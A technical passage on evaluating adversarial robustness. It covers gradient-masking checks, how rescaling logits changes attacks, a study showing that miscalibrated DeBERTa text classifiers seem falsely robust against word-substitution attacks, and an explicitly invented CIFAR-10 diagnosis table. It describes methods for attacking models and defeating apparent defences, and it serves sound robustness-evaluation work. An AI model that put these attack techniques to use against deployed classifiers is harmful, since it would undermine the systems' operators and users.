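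The linear estimate of the distance to an error, the logit gap divided by the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, allows a more direct test. The evaluator runs strong attacks at smaller and smaller ε to find the closest error, then calculates:

ratio = estimated distance / distance to the closest error found

A ratio of 10 means that the distance to the nearest error, as estimated from the gradient at the image, is at least ten times the true distance. A better search could only increase the ratio, because it could only find a closer error. A ratio near 1 is less informative, since the search may have missed closer errors.

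Gradient size can't replace this comparison. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) gauges masking partly by how much the loss rises along the gradient, but notes that this rise is also small in a robust network with useful gradients, because the decision boundary is further away.

*DRIFT* (2025) tests its own defence by comparing computed derivatives with the change in the loss over small steps in ten random directions. The two agreed closely, which is good evidence that the code computes the right derivatives. This check also needs careful interpretation, because a smoothed network would normally pass it too. Such a network's derivatives are correct at the image but are little help in predicting the logits a few brightness steps away.

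The other check is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much an attack could still raise the loss from its current image x_k. With an ℓ∞ limit, it equals:

FOSC = ε‖∇ₓL(x_k)‖₁ − (x_k − x) · ∇ₓL(x_k)

A value near zero is meant to indicate that the attack has converged, but it also occurs on a plateau, where the gradient is tiny, and at a local peak when the loss is higher elsewhere. Dividing the value by ε‖∇ₓL(x_k)‖₁ would correct for the size of the gradient, but wouldn't reveal higher peaks.

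*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) includes FOSC in a tool that screens networks for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the tool flagged had masked gradients. This figure comes from the tool's own developer, and it doesn't measure how many masked networks the tool missed.

### The same predictions, a different attack

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number T doesn't change their order, so the predicted class stays the same and any adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the original. But most attacks use more than the predicted class. Rescaling changes how cross-entropy weights the wrong classes, whether small differences are lost to rounding, and how large the logits are relative to fixed constants such as the Carlini–Wagner weight c.

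For example, a two-class text classifier might have a logit gap of 4. Removing word A lowers the gap to 3, and removing word B lowers it to 1. If the computer stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers, an attacker who ranks words by how much removing them lowers the predicted class's probability would see the following drops.

| Logits | Drop without word A | Drop without word B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.029 | 0.251 |
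| Multiplied by 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided by 1,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.00000075 |

In the second row, every probability rounds to 1, so the attacker can't tell which word matters. In the third row, B still ranks above A. But the smallest difference the computer can store is about 0.00000006, so a word that lowers the gap by 0.1 may appear to have no effect.

### False robustness in text classifiers

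Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that extreme overconfidence or underconfidence can make text classifiers appear up to three times as robust. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then rescaled its logits to make it extremely overconfident or underconfident. They attacked it with BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and with DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

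They also found that an adversarial training method called DDi-AT unintentionally produces overconfidence. It rescales every weight update to a fixed length, and this step alone raised average confidence from about 97% to 99.97%.

To undo the effect, the attacker chooses a new temperature for a copy of the model, attacks the copy and tries the resulting texts on the original. In simple recalibration, the attacker uses the temperature that minimises the average of −ln p_y on a labelled validation set. Alternatively, the attacker can search for the temperature at which a trial attack works best. The table shows accuracy under each attack. Clean accuracy was 88.96%, except for DDi-AT, where it was 87.90%.

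| Model | Temperature used by the attacker | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | Original | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident | Recalibrated | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Underconfident | Original | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident | Recalibrated | 31.52% | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
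| Underconfident | Found by search | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |
| DDi-AT | Original | 39.18% | 56.54% | 61.07% | 66.73% |
| DDi-AT | Recalibrated | 31.80% | 18.36% | 23.08% | 22.89% |

Recalibration removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the overconfident models. It failed on the underconfident model because it did not correct the model's confidence, which still averaged 50.00004% afterwards. Raina and colleagues suggest that the optimiser had difficulty finding a temperature between 0 and 1. On a four-class news task, overconfidence raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 31.63% to 84.79%.

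Transferring examples from the ordinary model exposed only part of the problem, leaving DDi-AT with 48.5% to 52.5% accuracy.

Raina and colleagues attribute the effect to noisy search signals. The ordinary and overconfident models ranked the words differently, with an average correlation of only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. Rounding is a likely cause of this mismatch. With two classes, the probability always rises with the logit gap, so in exact arithmetic, ranking words by the drop in probability would give the same order at every temperature.

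The study did not test label smoothing, which keeps probabilities far from these extremes. Smaller logits alone therefore probably don't explain why TextFooler succeeded less often against the smoothed model in Yang and colleagues' two-class film-review test. For a smoothed image classifier, multiplying the logits is usually the useful adjustment, because it shifts the cross-entropy attack's weight back towards the closest wrong class.

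### What remained after training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also divided the logits by T = 200 during training. On film reviews, this appeared to raise accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 18.79%, the figure for the same model trained at T = 1, to 56.62%. Recalibration lowered it to 26.83%, leaving a gain of 8 percentage points. The corresponding gains were 3 points under BAE, 10 under PWWS and 14 under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by 1 point.

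Results on other datasets were mixed. On a six-class emotion task, T = 20 made almost no difference. T = 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler by 5 points but lowered clean accuracy by 7. On the full news dataset, T = 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%, although moderate temperatures helped when the model trained on only 10,000 examples.

Raina and colleagues suggest that high-temperature training pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an attack has to change them more. Larger logits alone can't explain the gain, so the training must also have changed how the logits depend on the text.

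### A worked diagnosis

The results below are invented. They describe a CIFAR-10 network trained on ordinary photographs with α = 0.5 and tested on 1,000 images. Unless stated otherwise, ε is 8/255, and the same PGD code reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%.

| Line | Test (invented results) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean images | 95% |
| 2 | FGSM | 57% |
| 3 | PGD, 20 steps of 0.8/255, one start | 64% |
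| 4 | As line 3, nine starts | 55% |
| 5 | As line 3, one run for each wrong class | 17% |
| 6 | PGD, 200 steps of 2/255, one start | 29% |
| 7 | As line 6, 50 starts | 6% |
| 8 | As line 3, with ε and the step size 16 times larger | 35% |
| 9 | Random noise, 10,000 samples per image | 93% |
| 10 | Square Attack | 41% |
| 11 | PGD examples from an ordinary network | 48% |
| 12 | As line 3, all logits multiplied by 3 | 52% |
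| 13 | All attacks at ε = 8/255 combined | 2% |
| 14 | The same attacks combined at ε = 2/255 | 21% (ordinary network: 8%) |

The median estimated distance to an error is 9/255, and the median distance to the closest error found is 1.2/255.

FGSM did better than PGD, so PGD missed errors on at least 7% of the images. This makes line 3 weaker evidence of a strong defence than it would be on its own. Lines 4 and 5 both use nine runs per image, so the drop from 55% to 17% comes from choosing the target class. The untargeted loss was evidently leading the attack away from classes it could reach.

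Larger steps and a longer path reduce accuracy to 29% in line 6, and restarts reduce it to 6% in line 7. Line 8 uses ε = 128/255, at which the best attack would reduce accuracy to about 10% or less, so PGD failed on at least a quarter of the images. The good result in line 9 is weak evidence of robustness, because random noise rarely points towards the boundary.

Square Attack and the transferred examples both beat the PGD attack in line 3 without using the network's gradients, which is a sign that small gradients were hindering PGD. Neither beats the stronger white-box attack in line 7, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have missed this sign. In line 12, multiplying the logits lowers accuracy under attack by 12 points, even though it doesn't change the network's prediction for any input, so part of the apparent robustness depended on the scale of the logits.

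The median distances support the same conclusion, since the estimate is 7.5 times the distance to the closest error found. Line 13 counts an image as robust only if every attack fails, following the advice of Athalye and colleagues to use the best attack for each image. Two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy can leave 0% together if they fail on different images.

At ε = 8/255, this network has no useful robustness, since its true robust accuracy is at most 2% on these images. The 64% under PGD was almost entirely due to the attack's failures. At ε = 2/255, smoothing may have helped a little, but 21% and 8% are both upper bounds, and the smoothed network's bound is probably looser because the attacks worked less well on it. Before claiming a gain at ε = 2/255, the evaluator should add restarts until both figures stop falling.
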